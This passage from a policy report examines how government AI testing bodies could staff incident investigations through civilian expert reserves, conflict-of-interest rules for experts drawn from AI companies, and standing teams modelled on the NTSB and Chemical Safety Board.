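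By early December there was no public sign that the reserve had a manager, a budget or any members. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, spoke about recruiting technologists at a conference on 17 November, but FedScoop's account, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), does not mention the reserve. OPM may be working on it quietly, and the memorandum has a classified annex. A planner should ask OPM, but should not count on any members until OPM names them.

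It is also unclear whether the American centre could use the reserve. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, and OPM does not have to consult the Commerce Department. The reserve is meant to support "Federal efforts to address AI national security issues", which is broad enough to include the centre's testing. But if several agencies wanted the same people, the departments that helped design the reserve would probably get them first.

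The centre's leaders should therefore ask OPM now for a written agreement on how many reservists they could request, for how long, and who would pay. Ten reservists for 20 days would cost about $318,000 at the daily rate used earlier for permanent staff, or 3 per cent of the centre's annual $10 million. The cost should therefore not prevent an agreement.

### The other American proposals

The most detailed plan is the National AI Reserve Corps that LawAI proposed in 2025. A permanent office would recruit specialists, get them security clearances and run exercises. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and serve for short periods, up to 130 days a year, as Special Government Employees.

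Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggests a Tech Force Reserve with the same 130-day limit. It would begin as a War Department pilot, for which Congress could authorise $100 million for pay and clearances. Because the pilot is tied to military needs, the American centre would need a separate arrangement to benefit. OPM says the main Tech Force programme, which recruits technologists for full-time terms, already covers the Commerce Department, so a later expansion of the reserve could too.

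The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to create a Cleared AI Talent Reserve through the annual defence bill. It argues in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the reserve Trump ordered has neither its own funding nor a basis in law that would outlast his administration.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President, proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. They would mostly do ordinary work, such as advising, teaching and writing software. Members of Congress used the idea in a bill that year to create a National Digital Reserve Corps in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying and property. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's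 *National Digital Reserve Corps Act* (2021). Supporters tried again with a bill in 2023 and an amendment in 2024, but both failed.

| Proposal | Members | Home | Service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Reserve Corps (LawAI) | Experts from companies, universities and non-profits, and independent researchers | White House, Energy, Homeland Security or NIST | Up to 130 days a year, plus exercises | Proposal |
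| AI National Security Strategic Reserve (White House) | Experts from outside government | OPM, with Homeland Security | Not specified | Ordered, with no public sign of members |
| Cleared AI Talent Reserve (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Experts from industry or universities who hold clearances | Not specified | Short notice in a crisis | Proposal |
| Tech Force Reserve (Mahmood) | Technologists who keep their private jobs | War Department at first | Up to 130 days a year | Proposal |
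| National Reserve Digital Corps (NSCAI) | Civilian technologists | Individual agencies; GSA in the later bills | At least 38 days a year; 30 in the 2023 bill | Not law |

### Who may join

The hardest choice is whether to admit people who work for frontier developers. They know the newest models best, but their employer may be the company under investigation. LawAI would admit them, but the EU excludes them from its scientific panel of independent experts, which the AI Act created to advise the EU AI Office. The panel can have up to 60 members, and none may have ties to a company that provides AI models or systems.

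Panel members can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model they consider dangerous, and EU countries can ask for their help, sometimes for a fee. Excluding company staff removes the most obvious conflicts of interest but also rules out many of the people who have trained very large models. The panel is designed to give advice, and its members have no general duty to drop their other work and spend three weeks reading logs. A government that wants that kind of help needs a separate agreement with each person.

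Former officials are another good source of reservists. HSToday reports that a commission on public service, in its report "Inspired to Serve", proposed a cybersecurity reserve of former officials, starting with a pilot. Agencies would pay the reservists, keep their clearances active and credit their service towards a federal pension, according to the American Security Council Foundation's *Commission Suggests Creating Reserve Force of Civilian Cybersecurity Experts*.

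A reserve of former staff would suit both AI bodies, because many of their staff come for a "tour of duty" and then leave. Former staff already know the tools and the people. Suppose UK AISI's 100 technical staff stay for two years on average, so that about 50 leave each year. If half of them joined a reserve, it would have about 50 members after two years. The institute should ask people to join before they leave, while their vetting is current. LawAI notes that in the United States, someone who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance.

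Many former staff will go to frontier developers, so the reserve also needs academics and people from non-profits. It should also have a tier that doesn't require security clearance, for non-citizens and others who would work only on unclassified tests.

### Who should run it

LawAI compares four possible homes for its corps. The White House would attract good people, but it has few staff to run such a programme, and a new president might lose interest. The Energy Department has many scientists and long experience working with universities, but responding to emergencies is not its main job. NIST, which houses the American centre, knows which skills a crisis would need but has little money and little experience of crises.

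The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant experience. Its Surge Capacity Force lends federal employees to the disaster agency FEMA, and sent more than 1,000 of them to help after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and more than 2,000 during the hurricanes of 2017. This is good evidence that civilians will turn out in large numbers, although these civilians already worked for the government and their agencies had agreed to lend them. The department may also find it harder to recruit AI experts. Several researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a programme sponsored by the department, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work.

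Trump chose OPM, which is not on LawAI's list. OPM's recent record with the Tech Force is mixed. In May 2026, five months after the launch, OPM had hired roughly 200 of the planned 1,000 people, but only ten had started work, FedScoop reported. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. An Energy Department official complained that bringing recruits in took a long time even after the Tech Force had found them.

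Part of the problem is that OPM recruits people whom other agencies must then appoint, equip and pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* warned that this division of work could cause friction. If friction delays the start by two months, a full-time recruit still has most of a two-year term left, but a reservist has probably missed the crisis.

It would probably be best for OPM to handle appointments, clearances and the central list, so that agencies don't compete for the same people. The American centre would choose the model evaluators, keep accounts ready for them and direct their work. With about 30 staff, it could not do this for every specialism, so the Energy Department, for example, might manage the grid experts.

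### What should trigger a call-up

A reserve can go unused if the conditions for calling it up are too strict. Michigan set up a volunteer Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 to help with serious computer attacks. At first it could act only if the governor declared an emergency, and it had not deployed by the time a 2017 law removed that requirement.

The US National Guard, whose members serve part time, has been used more. Around 2019 it had about 3,900 people in 59 cyber units across 38 states. In July 2019 Louisiana's governor declared an emergency over ransomware attacks on school systems and sent Guard specialists to help. Governors also call out the Guard for floods and storms, so the procedure is familiar, whereas an AI reserve would have no such routine at first.

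An AI body could use three levels of call-up. Its director could phone any reservist for a few hours' advice, or call up as many as five people for ten days without anyone's approval. A larger call-up would need approval from a minister or, in the United States, a senior White House official. Phone advice matters because some decisions are made too quickly for anyone to travel or read a file. In June, officials talked to Anthropic for only about a day before restricting its models. In that time, a reservist could have told them by phone whether the reported jailbreak seemed unusual.

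The rules should also allow a call-up on suspicion, before anyone has confirmed which AI system is to blame. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and a reserve that had to wait for confirmation would have lost those five days.

### Pay and job protection

The 2023 bill for a digital reserve would have paid members up to $10,000 a year for at least 30 days' work, according to LegiList's *National Digital Reserve Corps Act*. An engineer on the AI industry's median pay earns more than $57,000 in that time. LawAI suggests paying members ordinary federal rates during a call-up, or more if Congress allows it, and wants employers to make up the difference.

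Special Government Employee status allows employers to top up the pay of experts who serve in government. This would work for experts from a large company or a rich university, but independent researchers have no employer to do this. They are also among the people most likely to be free of conflicts of interest, so a reserve with limited money should spend it on them first.

Britain's military reserve has a more generous rule. Reservists whose civilian jobs pay more than the forces can claim the difference when called up, to a total of £548 a day. That is about £200,000 a year, well above UK AISI's £145,000 ceiling. Employers can also claim some of the cost of replacing them. A civilian AI reserve could copy both rules, though the institute would need the Treasury's agreement to exceed its pay scale.

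American law gives military reservists the right to return to their jobs, and in 2022 Congress extended that right to FEMA's civilian reservists. That right does not automatically cover Special Government Employees, so members of an AI reserve would need a similar law, which LawAI recommends. The 2023 bill would have had the Labor Department write rules to protect members' jobs. A legal right would help most when a manager objects to someone leaving for three weeks, but it would do little for a researcher who fears losing the lead on a project, because no law can easily protect that role.

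The same bill would have fined reservists who refused an assignment. Fines might improve turnout a little, but they would probably put off many of the volunteers a new reserve needs. A simpler rule would remove anyone who refuses two call-ups without a good reason.

The terms should be easy to understand. The US military's reserves have many kinds of duty, with different pay and benefits. RAND's *Reserve Component Duty Status Reform* found that this complexity discourages volunteering and makes reservists harder to use. An AI reserve could avoid this problem with one contract covering exercises, phone advice and call-ups.

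### How many days a year

The NSCAI based its 38 days on the military reserve, whose traditional commitment is one weekend a month and two weeks a year. A hundred members serving 38 days each would supply 3,800 working days, the equivalent of 17 full-time employees. Members would also get to know the agencies well, but few people at a frontier developer could be away for more than seven weeks every year.

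LawAI suggests a lighter commitment of perhaps two exercises a year, held around major AI conferences that many reservists would be attending anyway. If each exercise lasted two days, reservists would serve four days in a year without a crisis.

The US Army has tried something in between. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI, as part-time officers who would serve about 120 hours (15 working days) a year. Their job is to advise the army, and four hand-picked people are too few to show how many others would accept such terms. But the case suggests that some senior people will serve two or three weeks a year.

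Estonia's cyber reserve relies on volunteers. After the cyber attacks on the country in 2007, IT professionals formed a cyber unit within the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary defence organisation. Members train unpaid alongside their ordinary jobs, and civilian authorities can ask for their help. The threat from Russia gives Estonians a strong reason to volunteer. Planners of an AI reserve in Britain or America should not assume that experts there will be as willing.

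Four days of training a year is a reasonable minimum for an emergency reserve. Members could also practise in their own time with Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Those who want to do more could work on ordinary evaluations for a few weeks, which would also let the permanent staff see who is good at the job.

### How many would turn up

The number of people enrolled is a poor guide to how many would be available. Suppose a reserve has 100 members and a crisis involves secret evidence. If 70 per cent of the members have the necessary clearance, 70 remain. If employers release 60 per cent of those, 42 remain, and if 80 per cent of those have no conflict of interest, about 34 can start work. These rates are illustrative, because no AI reserve has yet had a call-up large enough to measure them. The calculation can still be used to identify which improvement would help most.

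| Assumption | Available out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Rates as above | 34 |
| Every member has the clearance | 48 |
| Employers release 80 per cent | 45 |
| Employers release 30 per cent | 17 |

Clearances are the easiest to improve. Each new Top Secret clearance costs a little over $5,000, so clearing the other 30 members would cost at least $150,000 and add 14 available people, at about $11,000 each. The gain would be smaller if, as expected, some members failed the checks or were ineligible. In an unclassified incident, the reserve would have 48 people without any spending on clearances.

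The release rate is less certain and could change the result most. The 60 per cent in the example might be right for an attack on one power company, but if every frontier developer were checking its own models for the same fault, the rate could easily fall to 30 per cent or lower.

Even 34 people may not include enough with the right skills. The power-grid crisis described earlier needs 21 people in its busiest week, seven of them specialists in data forensics. If the 34 were spread evenly over LawAI's eight categories of skill, only about four would be forensic specialists. To have seven available at these rates, the reserve would have to enrol 21 forensic specialists. A planner should therefore set a recruitment target for each skill, at about three members for every person needed with that skill.

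### Objections to a reserve

LawAI's own study raises the problem that employers may be reluctant to lend experts for even a short time. A crisis makes those experts more valuable to their employers. They can also become unavailable quickly. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, reservists from METR or Redwood Research might already have been working on the case for OpenAI.

The reserve can reduce this risk by limiting how many members come from one employer. If no employer supplies more than ten of the 100 members, one employer's refusal removes at most ten people. Employers could also sign an agreement when a member joins, stating how much notice they need and when they may refuse. Britain's armed forces try to give reservists 28 days' notice, and employers can ask to delay or cancel a call-up that would seriously harm their business. An AI reserve would need much shorter notice, because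 the whole power-grid crisis lasts 28 days.

A company whose model caused the crisis might be very willing to send people, as LawAI points out, because helping could protect its reputation. The government would need to keep those staff away from any judgement about the company. For these reasons, a plan should rely mainly on academics, non-profits and former officials, and treat company staff as a bonus.

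Another objection is that skills go out of date. LawAI answers that reservists stay current through their ordinary jobs, which is largely right for technical knowledge. But reservists forget the government's procedures and software, and some will move into management and stop doing technical work. The EU appoints its scientific panel for two-year terms. An AI reserve could do the same and renew members only after a short practical test.

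The complaint that presidential orders do not last is strong. NSPM-11 itself cancelled the Biden administration's AI memorandum, National Security Memorandum-25, which was less than two years old. A law would be safer, and LawAI also prefers one because only Congress can allow higher pay. But supporters of a digital reserve have failed to get a law through Congress since 2021, and even a successful bill would need funding.

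It makes sense to start small under existing powers while seeking a law. Mahmood thinks the War Department could begin a pilot straight away with Special Government Employees, and the American centre could do something similar with ten people if it found a suitable appointment route. A pilot would also give Congress some evidence on who joins and who turns up, which none of the proposals yet has.

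### Using exercises to test the reserve

Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination. Their members come from different organisations, have rarely worked together and may not know whose orders to follow. LawAI recommends realistic technical simulations with the agencies involved, followed by a discussion of what went wrong.

Exercises at conferences would help members get to know one another, but they would overstate how many would turn up in a crisis. Everyone would have known the date for months, and their employers would already have let them travel. The reserve therefore also needs unannounced practice call-ups.

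The organisers could run an unannounced exercise by messaging 20 members chosen at random. They would record how many replied within four hours, how many had their employer's permission by the next morning, and how many had logged in and opened the test files by the end of the second day. At the rates in the example, about seven of the 20 would be available for secret work. If 18 people replied but only two could log in, the problem would be with the accounts, and recruiting more members would not fix it. Paying 20 people for two days would cost about $64,000 at the earlier daily rate.

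The permanent staff could then give the members who get through logs from an old incident, or a model that the body has already tested, and compare their findings with the known answer. This would show whether the instructions make sense to a newcomer and how many reservists one supervisor can manage. The exercise would ideally include a lawyer, a security officer and someone from a frontier developer, because any of them could delay a real call-up. The developer might discover, for instance, that its testing agreement does not allow reservists to use the model.

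A reserve that exists only on paper would fail such an exercise within hours. Phone numbers would be out of date, nobody would know who could approve the call-up, and managers would be hearing about the scheme for the first time. The body should run its first exercise as soon as it has 20 members, before paying to recruit the other 80, and use the results in its crisis plan. If only four of the 20 can start work within two days, the body should count a reserve of 100 as 20 people until a later exercise gives a better figure.

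## Handling conflicts of interest when experts come from AI companies

Conflicts of interest could rule out most of a reserve's members on the first day of a real crisis, even if the reserve does well in exercises. The people who best understand a failing model often work for the company that made it, own shares in that company or hope to return to it. The earlier estimate that 34 of 100 reservists could start work assumed that 80 per cent of those otherwise available had no conflict of interest. If only a third had none, the number would fall to 14.

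### How a conflict can distort the work

An expert may judge their own employer too kindly, even if they are honest. Someone who spent a year building a model's safeguards may be slow to accept that the safeguards failed. An expert from a competing company may exaggerate the danger, because restrictions on one developer send customers to the others. Either could leave with secrets, such as a rival's training methods or a software flaw that officials are keeping quiet until someone fixes it.

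An expert with no current ties to AI companies may still soften a finding in the hope of getting a job at one later. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes the "gravitational pull" of private employment on people in government. This pull also affects permanent staff, especially those on a tour of duty. The law does least about this risk because hoping for a job is not a financial interest, and American restrictions begin only when the person starts negotiating with an employer.

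### The American ban and the ways round it

*Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), section 208 of the US criminal code, bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they have a financial interest. Giving advice and investigating count as taking part, so even a temporary tester who never meets a minister can break the law. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the breach is wilful.

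The interests of a spouse, a minor child and a current employer count as the official's own. An engineer who sold all their shares in a company therefore couldn't investigate it for the government while still employed there. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains that the ban covers matters with a "direct and predictable effect" on the company. FEDweek reported a reminder from the same office that officials who own shares can't avoid the ban by arguing that one incident won't move the share price.

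An agency's ethics official can handle a conflict in several ways, but most are poorly suited to a short crisis. All of them depend on disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* notes that senior officials generally file public reports of their finances. Most temporary experts file confidential ones, which the ethics official should have before the expert starts work.

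Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt from conflict-of-interest rules. Shares in a private company are not exempt, whatever they are worth, and neither are restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that an employee receives over several years. The Office of Government Ethics treats these units as a potential conflict from the day the company grants them. Many AI companies pay their staff partly in such stock, so the exemption will help few of the people a government most wants to hire.

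If no exemption applies, the expert can recuse themselves, meaning they stay out of the matter. Recusal costs nothing and takes effect immediately. It works well for a permanent evaluator who owns shares in one developer and can still test other developers' models, but it is useless if the government hired the expert only for the matter in question.

A waiver lets the expert take part, but the official who appointed the expert must first decide in writing that the interest is too small to affect the work. The public can ask for a copy. An agency could probably defend a waiver for $5,000 of shares but not for $5 million. An archived guide to the law, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, says agencies often waive the ban for general policy while keeping the expert away from cases that involve a specific company. Emergencies usually involve one. Another type of waiver lets the need for an expert outweigh the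 conflict, but it covers only temporary members of formal advisory committees, which normally have to announce their meetings in advance.

The expert can also sell their shares. Regular officials can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into investments such as government bonds or diversified funds, but Special Government Employees can't get one. A reservist who sells $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing could owe up to 23.8 per cent in federal tax, or $238,000. That is about 19 times the roughly $12,500 that an agency can pay an expert for 20 days.

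Employees usually can't sell stock units that have not vested, meaning the units are not yet their property. The company could speed up the vesting, but if this counts as a special payment of more than $10,000 to someone entering government, it may bar that person for two years from cases involving the company. The ethics official should check the company's existing policy before anyone agrees to faster vesting.

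People who have already left a company face a milder rule. For a year after leaving, they should not work on a case involving their former employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. The agency can do so quickly, provided the person holds no stock.

| Rule | Regular official | Special Government Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on matters affecting their own finances | Applies | Applies |
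| Pay from an outside employer for government work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Tax deferral on a required sale | Available | Not available |
| Lifetime ban on representing others to the government in the same case | Applies | Applies |
| One-year limit on senior officials lobbying their old agency | Applies | Applies only after 60 days' service in the final year |

The lifetime ban covers representing an outside party, so a reservist can go back to an ordinary engineering job. But LawAI reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reads the rule more broadly and tells staff they can't work on a matter at MIT if they have worked on it for the government. A university researcher might turn down a call-up for that reason, so the agency should explain in writing what the ban covers when the person joins.

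Contractors' staff mostly fall outside these personal rules. A tester employed by a contractor could own a large stake in the developer under investigation without breaking section 208. The agency must still check the contracting company for conflicts, but this may miss an individual's shares. A call-off contract for AI testing should therefore require each named tester to make the same declaration as an official.

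### What the Justice Department changed in 2026

In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) loosened a related rule, Section 209, which stops outsiders from supplementing a regular official's salary. It concluded that stock units someone earned before entering government can generally keep vesting during their service. OPM says this conclusion binds the whole executive branch. The change helps the US Tech Force, whose managers come from more than twenty companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

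The opinion makes government service more affordable for these managers, but section 208 still applies to them. A manager from OpenAI may keep unvested stock while working for the government, but that stock would normally prevent them from investigating an OpenAI model. Planners who count Tech Force managers as surge staff should check which companies each manager could lawfully examine.

### The British rules

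Britain has no criminal law equivalent to section 208, although a serious abuse of office can be a crime. Civil servants must declare any shareholdings or other business interests, their own or their close family's, that their job could allow them to further. The department then decides whether they may keep the shares, must sell them or should stay away from certain work. This is more flexible than the American system, and an institute director with a good ethics adviser could settle a case in an afternoon. But it also depends more on the judgement of a director who, in a crisis, badly needs staff.

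An expert seconded from an AI company will normally return to it, so the secondment agreement should apply the civil service's rules on conduct, list the companies whose models the person may not examine, and specify what they may work on after going back. For example, if a secondee has seen a rival's confidential files, UK AISI could ask the employer to keep that person away from competing products for six months after they return.

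Civil servants who leave for an outside job may need permission under the Business Appointment Rules, which apply for two years to the most senior officials and usually for one year to others. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying. Long waits would discourage people from taking posts that last only a few weeks, so a narrow condition, such as no contact with the institute about the case for a year, would suit surge staff better.

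### Hogarth, Burns and the Army's executives

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and now UK AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic. The New York Times reports that he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the choice "expensive". Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. Shares worth £100,000 at the start of that period could have grown to £22.5 million, ignoring any dilution from new shares.

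The sale removed Hogarth's financial interest completely and is good evidence that some people will accept a large loss to do this work. But he was taking a leading role for several years, and an engineer who expects to serve for 20 days has much less reason to make the same sacrifice.

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director of the American centre. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction and had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded.

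A past job alone does not violate section 208. If Burns had no remaining financial interest, the usual remedy would have been to have a deputy handle Anthropic cases for a year after Burns left the company. That would have been awkward in April 2026, the month of Mythos, but workable. Given the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's removal is better evidence of political risk than of an ethics problem. Other experts may conclude that having worked for the wrong company could end their appointment. Agencies can reduce this fear by checking candidates' past employers before announcing an appointment and by writing down which ties disqualify a candidate.

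The US Army accepted the conflict of interest when it commissioned technology executives as reserve officers in 2025 and let them keep their company jobs. Two of their employers, Palantir and OpenAI, had contracts with the Defense Department. The Army said the officers would stay out of projects involving their employers. Critics said this was not enough, because an executive who advises the Army to use more AI helps the whole industry, including their own company, without mentioning it. This objection is strong for broad advice on what to buy, but it matters less in an incident investigation, where it is easier to identify the companies that stand to gain or lose.

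None of these rules covers a company that calls the government. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

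Amazon had conflicting interests because it also develops its own AI models, but there is no evidence that it acted in bad faith. Officials checked its findings with the NSA. A technical body could make such checks routine by noting a company's financial interests at the top of any report it submits and having the body's own staff repeat the main test before ministers act on the report.

### A worked case: fifteen specialists, ten with shares

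Suppose a privately owned developer's model has caused serious harm, and the American centre has found fifteen outside specialists. Ten hold shares or stock units in the developer or a rival. Of these ten, three work for the developer, three left it more than a year ago but kept their shares, and two work for a rival. The last two own a few thousand dollars' worth of shares in a listed company that owns a rival, a holding assumed to be small enough to be exempt.

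| Specialists | Explain the system | Run tests | Interpret results | Advise on restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with no shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two with small listed holdings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, preferably after selling |
| Three former staff with private shares | Yes, as witnesses | Only with a waiver | Only with a waiver | No |
| Three current staff of the developer | Yes, for the company | Only for the company | May correct errors of fact | No |
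| Two current staff of a rival | Only their own company's models | Only their own company's models | No | No |

The developer's staff should explain the system as company employees, without a government appointment. Section 208 applies only to people acting for the government, so it does not stop them from doing this. Knowingly giving false information to federal officials is a separate crime, which gives the staff a reason to be careful. The centre should ask for written answers signed by named engineers. On the first day, it should also ask the developer to release former staff from any confidentiality agreements that would stop them from talking.

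The centre can use seven people for the tests straight away. The three former employees would need waivers, which would be hard to justify if the shares are a large part of their wealth. They could maintain the centre's testing software instead, which would free permanent staff for the investigation. The rival's employees should not see the developer's confidential files, but they can run the same test on their own company's models and report whether the fault appears there too.

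The same seven would interpret the results. They could send the factual parts of a draft to the developer, give it 24 hours to request corrections, and record every request. The developer should not see the draft conclusions at this stage, because it might use the time to lobby against them.

Advice on restrictions needs the most care. Ordering the developer to withdraw its model could directly benefit the rival, so the two people with small holdings of listed shares would look bad even though the law exempts them. They should sell their shares before advising, which takes a day and costs little. For the three former employees, the table is stricter than the law, which would allow a waiver. Few people outside the centre would trust a recommendation to leave the model on sale from someone who owned shares in its maker.

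Seven people would be enough for the Hugging Face example but far short of the 21 needed in the power-grid crisis. The other eight still save time. One of the developer's engineers might explain in an hour a log format that outsiders would need days to work out.

UK AISI could let the three former employees run tests once they had declared their shares, and have others interpret the results. It would then have ten testers instead of seven. The director should record the reasons for this decision the same day, because MPs will probably ask for them.

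### Comparing the safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to let company experts supply facts but not decide the findings. Accident investigators have long relied on a similar division. The company can still influence the findings by choosing which facts to supply, so the centre should ask for complete logs rather than a summary and check a random sample of any work the company did. If 5 per cent of the company's test results are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 of them at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

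Mixed teams pair a conflicted expert with an independent one. The independent expert can catch biased readings of a log, but only if they know enough to disagree. Pairing also uses two scarce people for one job. Staff from several companies might also check one another, although they share an interest in avoiding strict rules for the whole industry. In the United States, pairing does not replace a waiver, so it is better suited to British teams, or to American teams in which the company's expert remains a witness.

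In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. The rules for American officials are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2021). A blind trust does little in a crisis. The owner knows which shares went in, so the conflict remains until the trustee sells them, and company rules often prevent staff from transferring private shares. The government must also approve the trust, which takes time. A blind trust could suit a director who will serve for years, but not a reservist.

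Publication lets outsiders check the work. It is also the only one of these safeguards that discourages testers from softening results in the hope of a future job, because they know other researchers may repeat the test. It can also expose when the body itself is cautious because it needs developers' goodwill to get access to their next models. The New York Times reports that UK AISI publishes research but keeps much of it private. The American centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and Transformer found that in May the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. Even when a finding must stay secret, the body can publish who worked on it, what interests they declared and which waivers they received.

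### How strict the rules should be

The case for looser rules is that strict ones leave the government with nobody who understands the problem. The Justice Department's opinion warned against "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting, as MeriTalk reported, and LawAI expects few experts to sell their holdings for a brief appointment. A volunteer will usually refuse 20 days' work if taking it costs them $238,000, as in the tax example.

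A finding is of little use if nobody believes it, however skilled its authors. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, warned that Tech Force recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer", according to Briefly's summary of a Nextgov article. Critics would make the same complaint about an investigation that cleared a developer if the developer's shareholders had written it, or one that condemned the developer if the authors came from its competitors.

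The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most of the technical work does not require anyone to judge a company. Governments can be lenient about who explains a system or maintains the tools, and apply strict conflict-of-interest rules to the few people who interpret results and recommend restrictions. This works only if the body has enough people who can meet those rules for every major developer. It should therefore keep a table showing which of its reservists could lawfully judge each leading AI company, and update it every six months. If only three could judge a company whose models are widely used, the body should recruit academics and former officials who hold no shares in that company until it has at least seven.

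## Keeping a standing investigation team

Outside experts who are free to judge a company still need a team to join, and someone has to start work before they arrive. Governments already keep small teams to investigate plane crashes, chemical explosions and disease outbreaks. These teams stay ready mainly by giving their members useful work they can drop at short notice.

### The go team

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It had 416 staff in September 2025, down from a high of 445, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The request includes $145 million for running costs, or about $326,000 for each full-time post. IFP's figure for the American AI centre, which includes all costs, is $454,000.

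The NTSB's rapid response group, the "go team", is a rota of specialists from across the agency rather than a separate unit. Those on duty must be reachable 24 hours a day. They keep tools and safety gear ready, but most don't pack a suitcase because they could be sent anywhere from Florida to Alaska. Staff at an operations centre work day and night to collect accident reports and support each deployment.

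A senior employee, the investigator in charge, leads the team, and every other investigator takes one part of the accident. For a plane crash, the parts are usually operations, structures, engines, aircraft systems, air traffic control, weather, human performance and survival. When the team goes to a major accident, a board member acts as spokesperson, a press officer handles reporters and another specialist looks after victims' families, so the investigator in charge can concentrate on the investigation. An AI body should also have other people handle outside contact, because ministers will otherwise keep calling the person reading the logs.

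The NTSB sends the team as quickly as possible but does not promise a fixed response time. When a business jet crashed in North Carolina at about 10:15 one morning in December 2025, the NTSB sent 16 people and planned its first press briefing for the next day. The investigator in charge had more than 25 years of experience. Specialists in operations, air traffic control and weather helped from Washington.

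Work at the scene typically lasts four to ten days, according to guidance from the NTSB (2024). Specialists may then move on to factories and laboratories, and the NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, as its guide *The Investigative Process* explains. A minister who must decide within a week whether to restrict a model can't wait that long. But the NTSB can issue safety recommendations at any point in an investigation, and an AI team would need the same freedom.

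### How manufacturers supply experts

The NTSB could not staff a major investigation alone. Its *Aviation Investigation Manual*, an older guide, allows for more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen organisations. These organisations, known as parties, usually include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline, the unions and the makers of the aircraft and engines.

An NTSB specialist leads each working group, and the parties' representatives are its members. An engineer from the manufacturer can explain how a part works, but the NTSB specialist decides what the group examines next. Only NTSB staff may depart from the agency's procedures. The parties can submit their own view of the cause but take no part in the board's analysis or decision.

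If eight group heads direct 100 specialists, each directs about 12, which is three times the ratio assumed earlier for AI reservists. The higher ratio is plausible because the parties' engineers already know the aircraft. An AI developer's engineers would know their own model equally well.

The board can still find against a company that has supplied experts. In January 2024 a panel came off a Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing was a party to the investigation, yet in June 2025 the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory staff properly. It also criticised the FAA's enforcement.

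The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* criticizes this system, questioning whether investigations that rely so much on outside help are independent. It describes a fatal crash to which the NTSB sent nobody, even after members of Congress asked it to. The agency blamed the pandemic. Company experts are a greater risk when no government investigator is there to supervise them, so an AI body that used this system should have at least one of its own staff in every group.

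### A small board with a backlog

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is much closer in size to an AI technical body. It had 42 staff and $14.4 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). Companies reported 120 serious incidents that year, and the board sent investigators to six.

The CSB also finished four reports, each of which took between 365 and 465 days from the first deployment. At that pace, a body that starts six investigations a year will have about seven open at any time, and the CSB had eight. Each new investigation therefore commits some of the staff for at least a year.

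A few vacancies can be enough to stop such a small body from keeping up. By 2021 the CSB had 14 unfinished investigations. Truthout's *Trump Shutters Federal Agency That Investigates Industrial Chemical Explosions* attributes this backlog to posts the first Trump administration left empty. Conflict between the board and its head also slowed the work. New leaders cleared the backlog by December 2023, but some of the cases dated from 2016.

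The board's future is still uncertain. It kept all but $400,000 of its funding for fiscal year 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*. In May 2026 its investigators were in Longview, Washington, where a ruptured chemical tank had killed 11 people. Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that under the President's proposed budget, the board might run out of money before they finished. A plan for an AI team should name the body that would take over its open cases if the team lost its funding.

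### Disease investigators

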